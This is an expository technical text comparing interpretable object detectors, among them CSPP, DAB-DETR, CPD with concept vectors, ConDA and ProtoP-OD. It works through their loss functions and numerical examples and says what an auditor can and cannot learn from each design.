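CSPP keeps CSP's centre and scale losses and adds two terms that shape the latent space:

$$L=\lambda_{\text{cluster}}L_{\text{cluster}}+\lambda_{\text{separation}}L_{\text{separation}}+\lambda_{\text{center}}L_{\text{center}}+\lambda_{\text{scale}}L_{\text{scale}}$$

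The cluster loss pulls the latent vectors at pedestrian centres towards the prototypes, and the separation loss pushes background vectors away from them. Feifel and colleagues describe both terms only in words, but Feifel gives formulas for the later version:

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{centres}}\min_{p}\|z-p\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{separation}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{background}}\min_{p}\|z-p\|^2$$

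N is the number of background positions. Both terms have a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for the scale loss and 0.1 for the centre loss. The centre loss weight is ten times the one used in *Center and Scale Prediction*.

The separation loss falls as background vectors move away from the prototypes, so in an unbounded space it could fall without limit. The sigmoid in the second step prevents this by capping every distance to a prototype at 16.

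Feifel's definition of background excludes everything inside a pedestrian's box. A box 66 pixels wide and 160 high covers roughly 650 positions. The cluster loss acts on the one at the centre, and neither loss term acts on the rest. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect the vector at a pedestrian's knee or shoulder to be either close to a prototype or far from it.

The two descriptions of the cluster loss also differ in a way that affects what four prototypes can represent. Feifel and colleagues describe reducing the distance to *all* prototypes, while the later formula uses only the nearest one. If p̄ is the mean of the four prototypes, the sum of squared distances from a latent vector to all of them is

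$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\|z-p_k\|^2 = 4\,\|z-\bar{p}\|^2+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\|p_k-\bar{p}\|^2$$

This loss is smallest when all four prototypes are identical, so it does not push them to specialise in, say, children or partly hidden people. Any specialisation has to come from the other loss terms.

The nearest-prototype formula lets prototypes specialise, but one that starts far from every pedestrian may never be the nearest and so may never be trained. To discourage this, Feifel adds a penalty, based on the Gini coefficient, that is high when a pedestrian's distances to the four prototypes are very unequal. The penalty can't ensure variety, because four identical prototypes would be equally far from every pedestrian and incur no penalty.

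### Decoding one box

Suppose that the centre map has a high confidence in row 120 and column 300, and that the scale head predicts a height of 160 pixels at the same position. (Its raw output would be the logarithm of 160, about 5.08.) Neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart, and without an offset head the best estimate of the centre is the middle of the cell:

$$x = 4\times(300+0.5)=1202,\qquad y=4\times(120+0.5)=482$$

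The width is 0.41 × 160 = 65.6 pixels, so the box runs from 1,169.2 to 1,234.8 horizontally and from 402 to 562 vertically. It is a candidate detection if its confidence is above 0.1. Non-maximum suppression then deletes it if its IoU with a more confident box is above 0.5.

The true centre may be up to 2 pixels away in each direction. If the height is exactly right, the IoU is still at least 0.92 for a box of this size and 0.76 for one 50 pixels high. The missing offset head therefore rarely causes a miss by itself at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it leaves less tolerance for height errors when the pedestrian is small.

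### What is structured and what isn't

In CSPP, Feifel and colleagues use all 256 numbers in a latent vector both to detect a centre and to predict the height. The latent space therefore has no separate parts for centres, scales and prototypes, though the name could suggest otherwise. The distances between the whole vector and the prototypes determine whether there is a centre at the vector's position in the grid, and the row and column give the centre's location. An ordinary layer calculates the height by multiplying each of the 256 numbers by a weight and adding the results.

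CSPP uses the prototypes only to compute the centre score, so two pedestrians at equal distances from every prototype can still have very different predicted heights. When CSPP misses a pedestrian because the box has the wrong size, the distances to the prototypes won't explain the error.

The scale head also limits how tightly pedestrians can cluster. If every pedestrian centre had the same latent vector, they would all have the same predicted height, so the latent space has to keep some difference between small and large pedestrians even while the cluster loss pulls them together. If all pedestrians lay within 0.5 of one prototype, no two could be more than 1 apart. The logarithms of 50 and 400 pixels differ by 2.08, so the scale head's weight vector would then need a length of at least 2.08 to separate those heights. Some of the spread around a prototype may therefore reflect size rather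 than clothing, posture or occlusion.

An auditor can calculate exactly how much a prototype contributed to a detection, but doesn't know which pixels brought the latent vector close to that prototype, because the backbone is as opaque as in CSP.

The prototypes are also hard to interpret. Feifel and colleagues describe no projection step like ProtoPNet's, so CSPP's prototypes are free vectors that don't correspond to particular images. For the later version, Feifel looked up the five pedestrians nearest to each of four prototypes and concluded that the prototypes' individual characteristics were hard to distinguish. An auditor who finds that a vector is close to prototype 3 can therefore tell that it resembles the vectors of pedestrian centres, but not what kind of pedestrian it represents.

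### Explicit box coordinates in DAB-DETR

A detector can also be built to represent position and size explicitly in its internal state. *DAB-DETR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for DETR, a detector that starts from 100 learned vectors called queries. Each query collects information from the image and produces at most one detection, so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression. Queries collect this information through attention, in which the network compares each query with the features at every position, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the features.

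DETR's queries have no stated meaning. When Liu and colleagues plotted the positions that individual queries favoured, some maps had two or more centres, while others covered areas too large or too small to be useful. They suspected that the multiple centres were the main reason DETR trains slowly, usually taking 500 passes through the data. Starting with fully trained queries and keeping them fixed barely sped up training, so the difficulty of learning the queries was probably not the cause.

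In DAB-DETR, each query consists of a box (x, y, w, h), which gives its centre, width and height, and a content vector, which carries information about the object's appearance. The attention to an image position (x, y) depends partly on how well its content matches and partly on this position score:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(PE(x)\cdot PE(x_q)\,\frac{w_{\text{ref}}}{w_q}+PE(y)\cdot PE(y_q)\,\frac{h_{\text{ref}}}{h_q}\right)$$

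The subscript q marks the query's box, and D is the length of the content vector. PE turns a coordinate into a vector of sines and cosines, and the dot product of two such vectors is largest when their coordinates are equal. The network computes the two reference sizes from the content vector. Dividing by the box's width makes attention fall off more slowly to the sides of a wide box, and dividing by its height makes it fall off more slowly above and below a tall one. For a pedestrian's box of 65.6 × 160 pixels, with equal reference sizes, the horizontal term has about 2.4 times the weight of the vertical term, so attention covers a tall, narrow oval.

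The detector has six layers of this kind and adjusts the box after each one. An auditor can draw the successive boxes on the image and see, for example, at which layer a box moved from a pedestrian to a nearby post.

The explicit boxes also improved accuracy. On COCO, a large benchmark of everyday objects, DAB-DETR reached an mAP of 45.7 after 50 passes through the training data, while DETR reached 43.3 after 500. The two models differ in other ways too, including DAB-DETR's use of 300 queries instead of 100, so tests of single components are more informative. DAB-DETR's mAP fell to 44.0 without the adjustment after each layer and to 45.0 without the correction for width and height. When Liu and colleagues changed only the queries in another detector, Deformable DETR, its mAP rose from 46.3 to 46.8.

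Liu and colleagues say that DAB-DETR makes the queries more interpretable, but their experiments measure accuracy and training speed. The geometry is readable because an auditor can see the area on which a query concentrates, although attention can also draw on features outside the box if their content matches well. Recognition remains opaque because the class still comes from ordinary layers applied to the content vector. CSPP instead adds structure to recognition and uses an ordinary layer to predict the height.

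### Latent parts in an interpretable R-CNN

Another option is to make the detector divide each object into parts. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures*, modified R-FCN, a detector that works in two stages, like Faster R-CNN. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object. The second divides each region into a fixed grid, scores every cell for every class and combines the scores. Wu and colleagues replace the fixed division with an AND-OR graph, which represents many ways of cutting the grid into rectangles. It has three kinds of node:

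- A terminal node treats a rectangle as one part and scores it by averaging a learned score map over it.
- An AND node cuts a rectangle into two and adds the scores of the pieces.
- An OR node compares the alternatives for a rectangle, which are to keep it whole or to cut it at one of several places, and selects the one with the highest score.

Even a 2 × 2 grid can be divided in eight ways, and Wu and colleagues use grids of up to 7 × 7. For each class, the selected alternatives form a parse tree that ends in a set of rectangles. These are the parts that produced the score, and they present them as the explanation of the detection. The detector selects parts separately for each region, so two people in different postures can have different parts.

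At the start of training, the score maps are random, so selecting the highest score would be arbitrary, and rectangles that were never selected would never improve. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with a "folding" stage, in which OR nodes average their alternatives so that every rectangle is trained. In the "unfolding" stage, the OR nodes then select the highest-scoring alternative.

This structure reduced accuracy very little. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes, the variants had an mAP between 80.2% and 82.1%, compared with 82.0% for the unmodified detector. On the 2012 version, the variant that Wu and colleagues tested had an mAP of 78.4%, compared with 78.3%. It was slower, at about 0.78 seconds per image instead of 0.36, although the code wasn't optimised.

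The parse tree records exactly which rectangles entered the class score, but the number of parts can be misleading. Wu and colleagues correct for the number of parts only at the top of the graph, after the OR nodes have chosen between wholes and parts. Suppose a rectangle scores 5 as a whole, while its two halves score 3 each. The OR node selects the halves because their sum is 6, even though their average is only 3. When scores are positive, the method can therefore favour smaller parts simply because it adds more scores. The tree also explains only the class score, since Wu and colleagues keep R-FCN's usual method for adjusting the box.

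Wu and colleagues show example images of the selected parts, but acknowledge that they have no good way to measure how interpretable the result is. An auditor may see a rectangle over a person's legs as a "leg" part, but training uses only boxes and class labels, so nothing requires that rectangle to represent legs, or to represent the same thing in the next image.

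## Reference vectors for named body parts

CSPP's prototypes determine the confidence of every detection, but an auditor has to guess what each one stands for. In the later version, neither the nearest pedestrians nor the distances help much in telling the four prototypes apart. Feifel plots the distances from each prototype to pedestrian centres and to background positions, and all four prototypes have distances in roughly the same narrow range, around 2.42 to 2.44.

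Feifel, Bonarens and Köster's *Leveraging Interpretability* (2021) introduced concept-based pedestrian detection (CPD), which fixes the meaning of its reference vectors before training. It uses concept vectors, which are reference vectors that labels tie to something named in advance, in this case a head, torso, arm or leg. Training pulls only positions labelled "head" towards the head vector, so nobody has to look up nearest neighbours to find out which vector stands for heads. The vector may still match the wrong things, but an auditor can now measure that error.

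Partly hidden pedestrians are another reason for the change. A detector that looks for centres is at a disadvantage when a parked car covers the middle of a person's body. Feifel points out that the detector may have recognised the visible head and arms, but a box doesn't show this. A map of body parts would, and software could also use the map to check whether a box is plausible.

### Four vectors and a map of body parts

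CPD computes a grid of latent vectors in the same way as CSPP, and four branches use this grid. Three of them predict the centre, scale and offset with ordinary convolutional layers. The fourth compares latent vectors with the four concept vectors and gives each position a probability for each body part. Fixed layers then enlarge these probability maps to image size, producing a body-part segmentation that marks the pixels belonging to heads, torsos, arms and legs.

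Feifel also trained a counterpart called CSOS, which predicts the same boxes and body parts but uses ordinary layers for the segmentation too. CSOS needs a fifth class for background, whereas CPD has no background vector and counts a position as background if it is too far from all four concept vectors.

### The critical distance

To decide whether a latent vector z belongs to a part with concept vector c, CPD computes their squared distance Δ and converts it into a probability:

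$$\Delta=\|z-c\|^2,\qquad p=\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\mu-\Delta}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}+\eta\right)$$

The fraction is the same batch normalisation as in CSPP, except that μ and v are the mean and variance of Δ. The learned numbers β and η are the scale and shift that CSPP leaves out. CPD also drops CSPP's logarithm and uses the negative squared distance to measure similarity.

CPD accepts the vector as an example of the part if p is above 0.5, which happens when the expression in brackets is positive. If β is positive, this is the same as requiring Δ to be below a critical distance:

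$$\delta^{*}=\mu+\frac{\eta}{\beta}\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$$

(The dissertation prints this formula with −μ, but the steps that lead up to it give +μ.)

Suppose that squared distances to the head vector have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that training has produced β = 4 and η = −10. The critical distance is then 1.0 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Because this is a squared distance, CPD accepts the vectors inside a ball of radius 0.71 around the head vector:

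| Squared distance | Probability of "head" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | accept |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | boundary |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | reject |

CPD makes a separate decision for each part, so unlike CSPP with four prototypes, it has such a boundary for every reference vector. A position on the edge of a sleeve can therefore count as both arm and torso, and a position on the road should count as neither.

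The critical distance depends on learned numbers and on the data used to calculate the mean and variance. If the mean in the example were 0.9, the critical distance would be 0.4, and a vector at 0.45 would no longer count as a head even though neither it nor the head vector had moved. An auditor who tests the detector against the critical distance has to use the mean and variance stored in the finished model.

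### Concentrating each part and separating it from the rest

CPD keeps the usual losses for centre, scale and offset, and adds a segmentation loss that compares the enlarged part maps with the labels pixel by pixel. Further terms arrange the latent space. The cluster loss concentrates each part around its concept vector:

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{(z,c)\,\in\,\text{matches}}\|z-c\|^2$$

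A match pairs a latent vector with the concept vector for its labelled part, and N⁺ is the number of matches. In CPD, this loss applies to every position that shows a labelled part, not only to pedestrian centres, so it also specifies where the vector at a pedestrian's knee should lie in the latent space.

Each position counts equally, which favours people close to the car. A pedestrian 400 pixels high covers about 64 times as many positions as one 50 pixels high, whose arms may be narrower than a single 4-pixel cell. The cluster loss also keeps pulling on a vector that is already inside the critical distance, which can erase differences an auditor might want to see, such as those between children's legs and adults' legs.

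The separation loss pushes vectors away from concept vectors that don't match them:

$$L_{\text{separation}}=\frac{1}{N^{-}}\sum_{(z,c)\,\in\,\text{mismatches}}\Big(\psi(\Delta)\,(\delta'-\Delta)\Big)^2,\qquad \psi(\Delta)=0.0001^{\,(\Delta-\delta^{*})/(\delta'-\delta^{*})}$$

N⁻ is the number of mismatches. The safety margin δ′ is three times the critical distance, a multiple that Feifel calls arbitrary. The weight ψ is 1 at the critical distance and falls to 0.0001 at the safety margin. In the example, the safety margin is 1.5. A patch of road at a squared distance of 0.3 from the head vector, which CPD would wrongly accept as a head, adds about 57 to the sum. It would add 1 at the critical distance of 0.5, 0.13 at 0.6, and almost nothing at 1.0.

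Training therefore concentrates on the vectors that CPD confuses, or nearly confuses, with a part. In the prototype-based detector, by contrast, the separation loss is a negative squared distance, which gets steeper as the distance grows. It therefore pushes a background vector that is already far from its nearest prototype harder than one close by.

Feifel applies the separation loss twice, once with a weight of 0.1 to keep the parts apart from each other and once with a weight of 10 to keep them apart from the background. The cluster loss also has a weight of 0.1. The heavier background weight makes sense in a pedestrian detector, because mistaking a post for a leg is worse than mistaking an arm for a torso.

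### ConDA: from rendered streets to photographs

Part labels are expensive to draw by hand, and annotators easily mislabel people in crowds or behind cars. Software that renders artificial street scenes can label every pixel, but detectors trained only on rendered images do poorly on photographs. People have no trouble recognising both rendered and photographed arms as arms. *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2023) uses this as the basis for a training method called ConDA (concept-based domain adaptation).

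ConDA first trains CPD on labelled synthetic images (9,885 in the dissertation). Feifel and colleagues cover the background and body parts with randomly chosen textures to make the network rely more on shape than on texture. They also vary properties such as brightness, contrast and blur.

They then add photographs without labels. In the dissertation these are the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, the collection on which CityPersons is based. Training continues with three copies of the network:

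- The oracle stays fixed and produces labels for the photographs.
- The student learns from the true labels of the synthetic images and the oracle's labels for the photographs.
- The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and the teacher becomes the finished detector.

Since the oracle makes mistakes, the student learns only from its more confident predictions. A box with a centre confidence above 0.6 counts as a pedestrian, and boxes between 0.1 and 0.6 are left out of the loss. For body parts, Feifel and colleagues count a position as an example of a part if its probability is above 0.8, and as a negative example if it is below 0.1. In the numerical example, these thresholds correspond to squared distances below 0.43 and above 0.61. The dissertation uses 0.6 and 0.4 instead, which would exclude only squared distances between 0.48 and 0.52, so the student would learn from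 many more doubtful positions.

The concept vectors give synthetic and real images a common target. The cluster loss pulls heads towards the same head vector in both rendered images, where true labels identify them, and photographs, where the oracle does. The 2023 version of this loss uses the fourth power of the distance, so a vector at distance 1 counts 16 times as much as one at distance 0.5. The dissertation uses the squared distance, so it counts four times as much. On photographs, the separation loss keeps parts away from the background but not from each other.

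ConDA also recalculates the teacher's normalisation statistics on the photographs, so the critical distance can change even where the concept vectors stay almost the same.

The student starts as a copy of the oracle, so the first updates on photographs mostly reinforce the network's existing predictions. If the oracle labels a bollard as a leg with high confidence, the student learns to move bollards closer to the leg vector, and the oracle's label never changes. A short distance to "leg" in a photograph then partly reflects the oracle's label, so it can't confirm that the label is right. ConDA improves detection on photographs compared with training on synthetic images alone, but an auditor still needs photographs with hand-drawn part labels to find such errors.

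Choosing the final model also requires some real labels. Feifel evaluates the network on labelled Cityscapes validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score.

### What named parts make possible, and what they require

An auditor can't check free prototypes against a correct answer, because nobody has labelled any position "prototype 3". With CPD, the auditor can score the part maps against labels by IoU, which can reveal serious failures. In the 2023 paper, Feifel and colleagues trained CPD on labelled photographs instead of synthetic images. The torso, arm and leg maps had IoUs between 63% and 70%, but the head map had an IoU of 0, so the model hadn't learned to mark heads at all. This failure isn't apparent from the average over all classes, which was 59.8%. Feifel and colleagues don't comment on the cause.

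This advantage comes more from the part labels than from the concept vectors. CSOS has no concept vectors, but it also produces part maps that an auditor can compare with labels. Concept vectors also let an auditor check the latent space directly, because latent vectors from legs should lie inside one particular ball and those from the street should lie outside it. Feifel bases several of his assurance metrics on this condition.

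Someone also has to draw or render the part labels and decide in advance which parts to name. CPD usually uses four part labels for a pedestrian. *Leveraging Interpretability* also covers hands and feet, according to Feifel, but no list of body parts includes everything that might help a detector find people. Pushchairs, umbrellas, shadows and zebra crossings have no concept vector, so their influence on the boxes won't appear in the part map. The map also doesn't record which person an arm belongs to, which makes it less useful in a crowd.

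Feifel suggests that future systems could discover concepts without labels by grouping similar image regions, and that people could then inspect the results. This would remove the fixed vocabulary, but somebody would again have to work out what each group means.

### Whether the box score depends on the detected parts

In CPD, the centre branch calculates a box's confidence from the latent grid with its own convolutional layers, in parallel with the part branch. This calculation doesn't use the distance to any concept vector. If an auditor replaced all four concept vectors in a trained model with random numbers, the part maps would become useless, but every candidate box would keep its position, size and confidence. The abstract of *Leveraging Interpretability* itself calls the box prediction "non-interpretable".

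The part maps can affect the final list of boxes only through a plausibility rule, which is applied after non-maximum suppression and deletes any box that contains no body-part pixel. The rule can remove a false detection on an empty stretch of road, but it can't raise a low score or create a box around a person whose head and arms the part branch has found. It is also easy to satisfy, because a box of 66 × 160 pixels contains more than 10,000 pixels and a single one showing a neighbour's arm is enough. In the 2023 paper, the rule keeps a box if the part probabilities inside it add up to more than zero. A sigmoid's output is always above zero, so the rule as written would never reject a box. It presumably applies to the part maps after a threshold.

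The model that failed to mark heads is consistent with this separation. At one false positive per image, it missed 4.9% of pedestrians in the "reasonable" subset, compared with 3.9% for the counterpart with an ordinary segmentation branch. This shows that a detector of this kind can find most pedestrians without recognising heads as a named part. The model's boxes may still have depended on heads, if the centre branch used features of heads that the part branch failed to pick up.

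Training creates a less direct connection, because the branches share a backbone and the part labels help to shape its features. The centre branch may well use some features that encode heads or legs, but nothing in the architecture requires it to. Feifel writes that CPD learns all its tasks in a shared latent space, but his diagram places an additional 3 × 3 convolutional layer in the part branch before the distances are calculated. If the diagram is accurate, the centre branch does not use the vectors that gather around "head" and "leg".

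To find out whether a box depends on a person's legs, an auditor has to change the legs in the image and measure how the detector's confidence changes. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* describes a framework that estimates the relevance of each body part this way. It requires many passes through the network, but it works on any pedestrian detector, with or without concept vectors.

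To combine CPD's named parts with CSPP's direct link to the confidence, a detector would have to calculate its confidence from those parts. Concept bottleneck models do this for classification. They first predict named concepts and then compute the class from those predictions alone, although the concept scores can also carry information about other things. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023) uses such a model as an external check. It predicts concepts such as "arm" and "leg" for the image inside each box, derives a class from them, and compares that class with the detector's output. This can reveal disagreements, but the detector's score still doesn't depend on the concepts.

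CPD has no module that assembles a pedestrian from detected parts. For future work, Feifel proposes connecting the parts with a graph neural network, which processes objects and the links between them, and then matching the assembled pedestrians to the boxes. Matching alone would still be a plausibility check. The parts would explain a box's score only if the detector also calculated that score from the assembled pedestrian.

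## Prototypes in detectors of many classes

CPD doesn't use its concept vectors to compute boxes, so they can't explain why it made a detection. The same problem arises with many classes, because prototypes explain a detection only to the extent that the detector computes it from them. Some detectors compute their entire output only from the information that passes through the prototypes. Others compute only the class scores this way, or use prototypes in training and leave them out of the finished detector.

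### A prototype layer in front of the detection head

*ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) adds prototypes to Deformable DETR, a detector that uses queries and attention. Deformable DETR's backbone computes a map of feature vectors, which a transformer turns into boxes in two stages. In the encoder, the positions of the map exchange information. In the decoder, the queries then collect information from these positions and become detections. ProtoP-OD inserts a "prototype neck" between the backbone and the encoder. The transformer receives information about the image only through this neck, so scrambling the prototypes would ruin the boxes as well as the explanations.

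The standard version has 300 prototypes. Before training, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues assign each one to a class of the COCO benchmark, with seven for people and three or four for every other class. At each position, the neck then works in four steps:

1. Two ordinary layers adapt the backbone's vector to the task, which gives a vector h of 256 numbers.
2. The neck takes the dot product of h with each prototype and adds a learned constant. This gives 300 similarity scores.
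3. It normalises the scores into 300 activations, which are never negative and add up to 1.
4. Another layer re-embeds the activations, which means that it converts them into a new vector for the transformer.

In symbols, with p for a prototype, s for a score and a for an activation, this is

$$s_k=p_k\cdot h+b_k,\qquad a=\text{normalise}(s_1,\dots,s_{300}),\qquad z=\text{ReLU}(Wa+c)$$

where W, b and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The activations of one prototype at all positions form its prototype map. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these compete with each other, so one can gain activation at a position only if others lose it.

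### What each normalisation lets through

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues try three ways of normalising the scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. Since powers of e are always positive, every prototype keeps some activation. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, propose an alternative that can produce exact zeros. Sparsemax returns the set of non-negative numbers with a sum of 1 that lies closest to the scores. It does this by subtracting a threshold τ from every score and replacing negative results with 0:

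$$a_k=\max(0,\ s_k-\tau),\qquad \tau=\frac{\big(\sum_{j\in A}s_j\big)-1}{|A|}$$

A is the set of prototypes with scores above the threshold. The third option, winner-takes-all, gives the prototype with the highest score an activation of 1 and all others 0.

Suppose that a position lies on someone's collar and that there are only three prototypes, which respond to heads, bodies and ties. Their scores are 2.0, 1.6 and 0.3. For softmax, the three powers of e are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.35, and dividing by their sum gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. For sparsemax, keeping all three prototypes would put the threshold at 0.97, which is above the tie's score, so the tie drops out. With the other two, the threshold is (2.0 + 1.6 − 1)/2 = 1.3, and the activations are 0.7 and 0.3. The first row of this table gives these results, and the other rows show what happens when the scores change:

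| Scores (head, body, tie) | Softmax | Sparsemax | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2.0, 1.6, 0.8 | 0.51, 0.34, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2.0, 2.1, 0.3 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.08 | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| −3.0, −3.4, −4.7 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

When the tie's score rises to 0.8, only softmax's output changes. When the body's score rises slightly above the head's, softmax and sparsemax shift a little activation to the body, while winner-takes-all shifts all of it.

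All three scores are 5 lower in the last row than in the first, but the activations are the same. Martins and Astudillo prove that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the output of softmax or sparsemax, and it can't change which score is highest. The neck therefore discards the overall quality of the match. A position that matches every prototype badly can have exactly the same activations as one that matches some of them well, so an auditor who wants to find unfamiliar inputs has to examine the scores before normalisation.

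The softmax version also restricts information less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The logarithms of its activations are the original scores minus one unknown constant. That gives 300 equations for 257 unknowns (the 256 numbers in h and the constant), so unless the prototypes are arranged unusually, the transformer could in principle recover h exactly. Some of this information may be in the many weak activations, which a map of the strongest few prototypes doesn't show. In the standard version, the strongest prototype accounts for only about a third of the activation at an average position.

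With winner-takes-all, the neck passes on only the index of the winning prototype at each position. There are 300 prototypes, so this takes about 8.2 bits per position, or less than 4 kilobytes for an image with a grid of 50 × 75 positions. Positions with the same winner give the transformer the same vector. If one prototype wins on both a child's head and an adult's, the transformer can distinguish them only by their surroundings. A picture that colours each position by its winning prototype would therefore contain everything the transformer receives about the image. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues suggest that the explanation can be complete in this sense only for winner-takes-all, which was also the least accurate version they tested.

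Sparsemax lies between softmax and winner-takes-all, with about eight of the 300 prototypes active at an average position. How selective it is depends on the size of the scores, because a prototype that leads all others by 1 or more gets the whole activation. If training multiplied every score in the first row by 2.5, the head would lead by exactly 1 and sparsemax would match winner-takes-all. With the same multiplied scores, softmax would still give the body 0.27 and the tie 0.01.

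### Training through zeros

Exact zeros make the maps easier to read, but they complicate training. A network learns by changing its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With winner-takes-all, a small change in a score usually doesn't change the result, so there is no direction to follow. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues use a common workaround called straight-through estimation. The network uses only the winner to compute its output, but it computes the corrections to its parameters as if the winner-takes-all step weren't there. They also divide these corrections by about 100, because they found that training then worked acceptably.

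Sparsemax has a milder form of the same problem. Martins and Astudillo show that its output doesn't respond to small changes in a score below the threshold. A prototype that stays below the threshold at every position in every image therefore never improves. This probably explains the untrained, unused prototypes that Rath-Manakidis and colleagues found in the sparsemax version of their detector.

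The standard version mostly uses softmax, but applies winner-takes-all to a random share of the training images, which grows from 0 to 5% during training. For those images, the transformer receives only the winning prototypes. This encourages the network to make the most informative prototype the strongest one, so a map of winners is more useful to a reader even when the detector runs with softmax.

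### The alignment loss

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues use an alignment loss to connect each prototype to its assigned class, which none of the previous steps does. The loss rewards the network for activating person prototypes on people and bird prototypes on birds. The boxes in the training data show where each object is, but they also include some background, especially in the corners. The loss therefore weights positions near the centre of a box more heavily, using a Gaussian function centred on the box. Its standard deviation is a sixth of the box's width horizontally and a sixth of its height vertically.

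For a box 60 pixels wide, the horizontal standard deviation is 10 pixels. Halfway from the centre to the left or right edge, the weight has fallen to 32% of its maximum, and at the edge it is 1%. About three quarters of the total weight lies in the central quarter of the box's area. The loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}-\log\Big(0.001+\sum_i m_d(i)\sum_{k\in C(d)}a_k(i)\Big)$$

where D is the number of objects, m is the weight of position i for object d, and C(d) is the set of prototypes assigned to that object's class. The double sum is the weighted share of activation that belongs to the correct class. If this share is 0.8, the object adds 0.22 to the sum over objects. A share of 0.1 adds 2.29, and a share of 0 adds 6.91.

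Overlapping objects create a conflict, since a position on a tie also lies in its wearer's box. Suppose the tie covers 5% of the weight in the person's box. Assigning all of the tie's positions to tie prototypes makes the person's loss term only 0.05, whereas assigning them to person prototypes makes the tie's term 6.91. The alignment loss therefore favours the smaller object here. In practice, however, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues report that ProtoP-OD has difficulty with rare classes that often appear beside common ones, and may misclassify them by relying on the common class's prototypes.

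The loss adds up all the prototypes of a class, so it is the same whether a head activates the first or the seventh prototype for "person". Any specialisation has to come from the detector's other losses. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues show that some person prototypes respond mainly to heads or bodies, while two book prototypes separate upright books from books lying on their sides. Other prototypes mark the gaps between people or the edges between overlapping teddy bears. These boundaries help the detector separate neighbouring objects of the same class, but they would probably not appear on the list of body parts that CPD requires someone to draw up in advance.

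### Reading ProtoP-OD's maps

An auditor can't take an active person prototype as a sign that a person is present. ProtoP-OD has no background prototype, and since the activations at every position add up to 1, even road and sky have to activate something. The alignment loss also pushes background towards the class prototypes, because its Gaussian weights extend into the background around each object. As a result, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues explain, background areas activate prototypes of the more common classes. In a version with only 150 prototypes, one person prototype responded to both torsos and background. A prototype's assigned class is therefore a poor substitute for checking many images to see when it responds.

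To explain a single detection, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues average its query's attention to each position across all decoder layers, then multiply the resulting map by the prototype maps. The product highlights, for example, a head prototype where the query for one person collected information.

This product is less direct than it looks, because the encoder mixes information between positions before the queries collect any. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues limit the encoder to two layers to keep its output similar to the prototype features, but even one layer can carry information across the image. High attention at a position with an active head prototype may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the image. They call the explanations faithful and causally relevant, which is reasonable for the neck as a whole because the transformer gets all its information about the image from the neck.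 To confirm this for one box, an auditor would have to remove the head prototype's activation and see whether the box changes, an experiment that Rath-Manakidis and colleagues suggest as future work.

### One prototype per class at each scale

*HiProto* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead places the prototypes at the end of the detector. The revised version of the method is called PIEDet. The method is meant mainly for dark and hazy images and modifies YOLOv8, a fast detector that predicts boxes at every position of three maps. Neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart on the finest map, 16 on the middle one and 32 on the coarsest. Each map has one branch for class scores and another for box coordinates.

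PIEDet gives each map one prototype per class and one for background. On ExDark, a set of low-light photographs with 12 classes, that makes 13 prototypes per map and 39 in total. The score of class k at a position with latent vector f is

$$S_k=\sigma(p_k\cdot f+b_k)$$

This has the form of a normalised linear classifier, like CSP's centre head. Xiang and colleagues note that the weights of such a layer can be interpreted as prototypes, and they also draw "prototype response maps" for unmodified YOLOv8. PIEDet's new elements are the background prototype and the losses that shape the prototypes and latent vectors.

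The sigmoid preserves some information that ProtoP-OD's normalisation removes. Scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.3 become 0.88, 0.83 and 0.57. Lowering all three scores by 5 gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. An auditor can therefore tell a poor match to every class from a good match to several. But the classes no longer compete, so a position can score high for both "car" and "background".

### Singular values and right angles

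The first of PIEDet's two additional losses keeps the prototypes of different classes apart. Xiang and colleagues stack the prototypes of one map as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. The loss is the total difference between these values and 1:

$$L_{\text{PR}}=\sum_{k}|\sigma_k-1|$$

Here σ with a subscript is a singular value, not the sigmoid. All singular values equal 1 exactly when every prototype has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. For two prototypes, the loss works out as follows:

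| Two prototypes | Singular values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, at 90° | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 |
| Length 1, at 60° | 1.22 and 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Length 1, identical | 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 |
| Length 2, at 90° | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last row shows that the loss also controls the prototypes' length. The alternative that Xiang and colleagues tested, a penalty on the angle between each pair, would be 0 for that row. If the prototypes reach equal length and the learned constants are also equal, the highest-scoring class at any position is the one with the nearest prototype.

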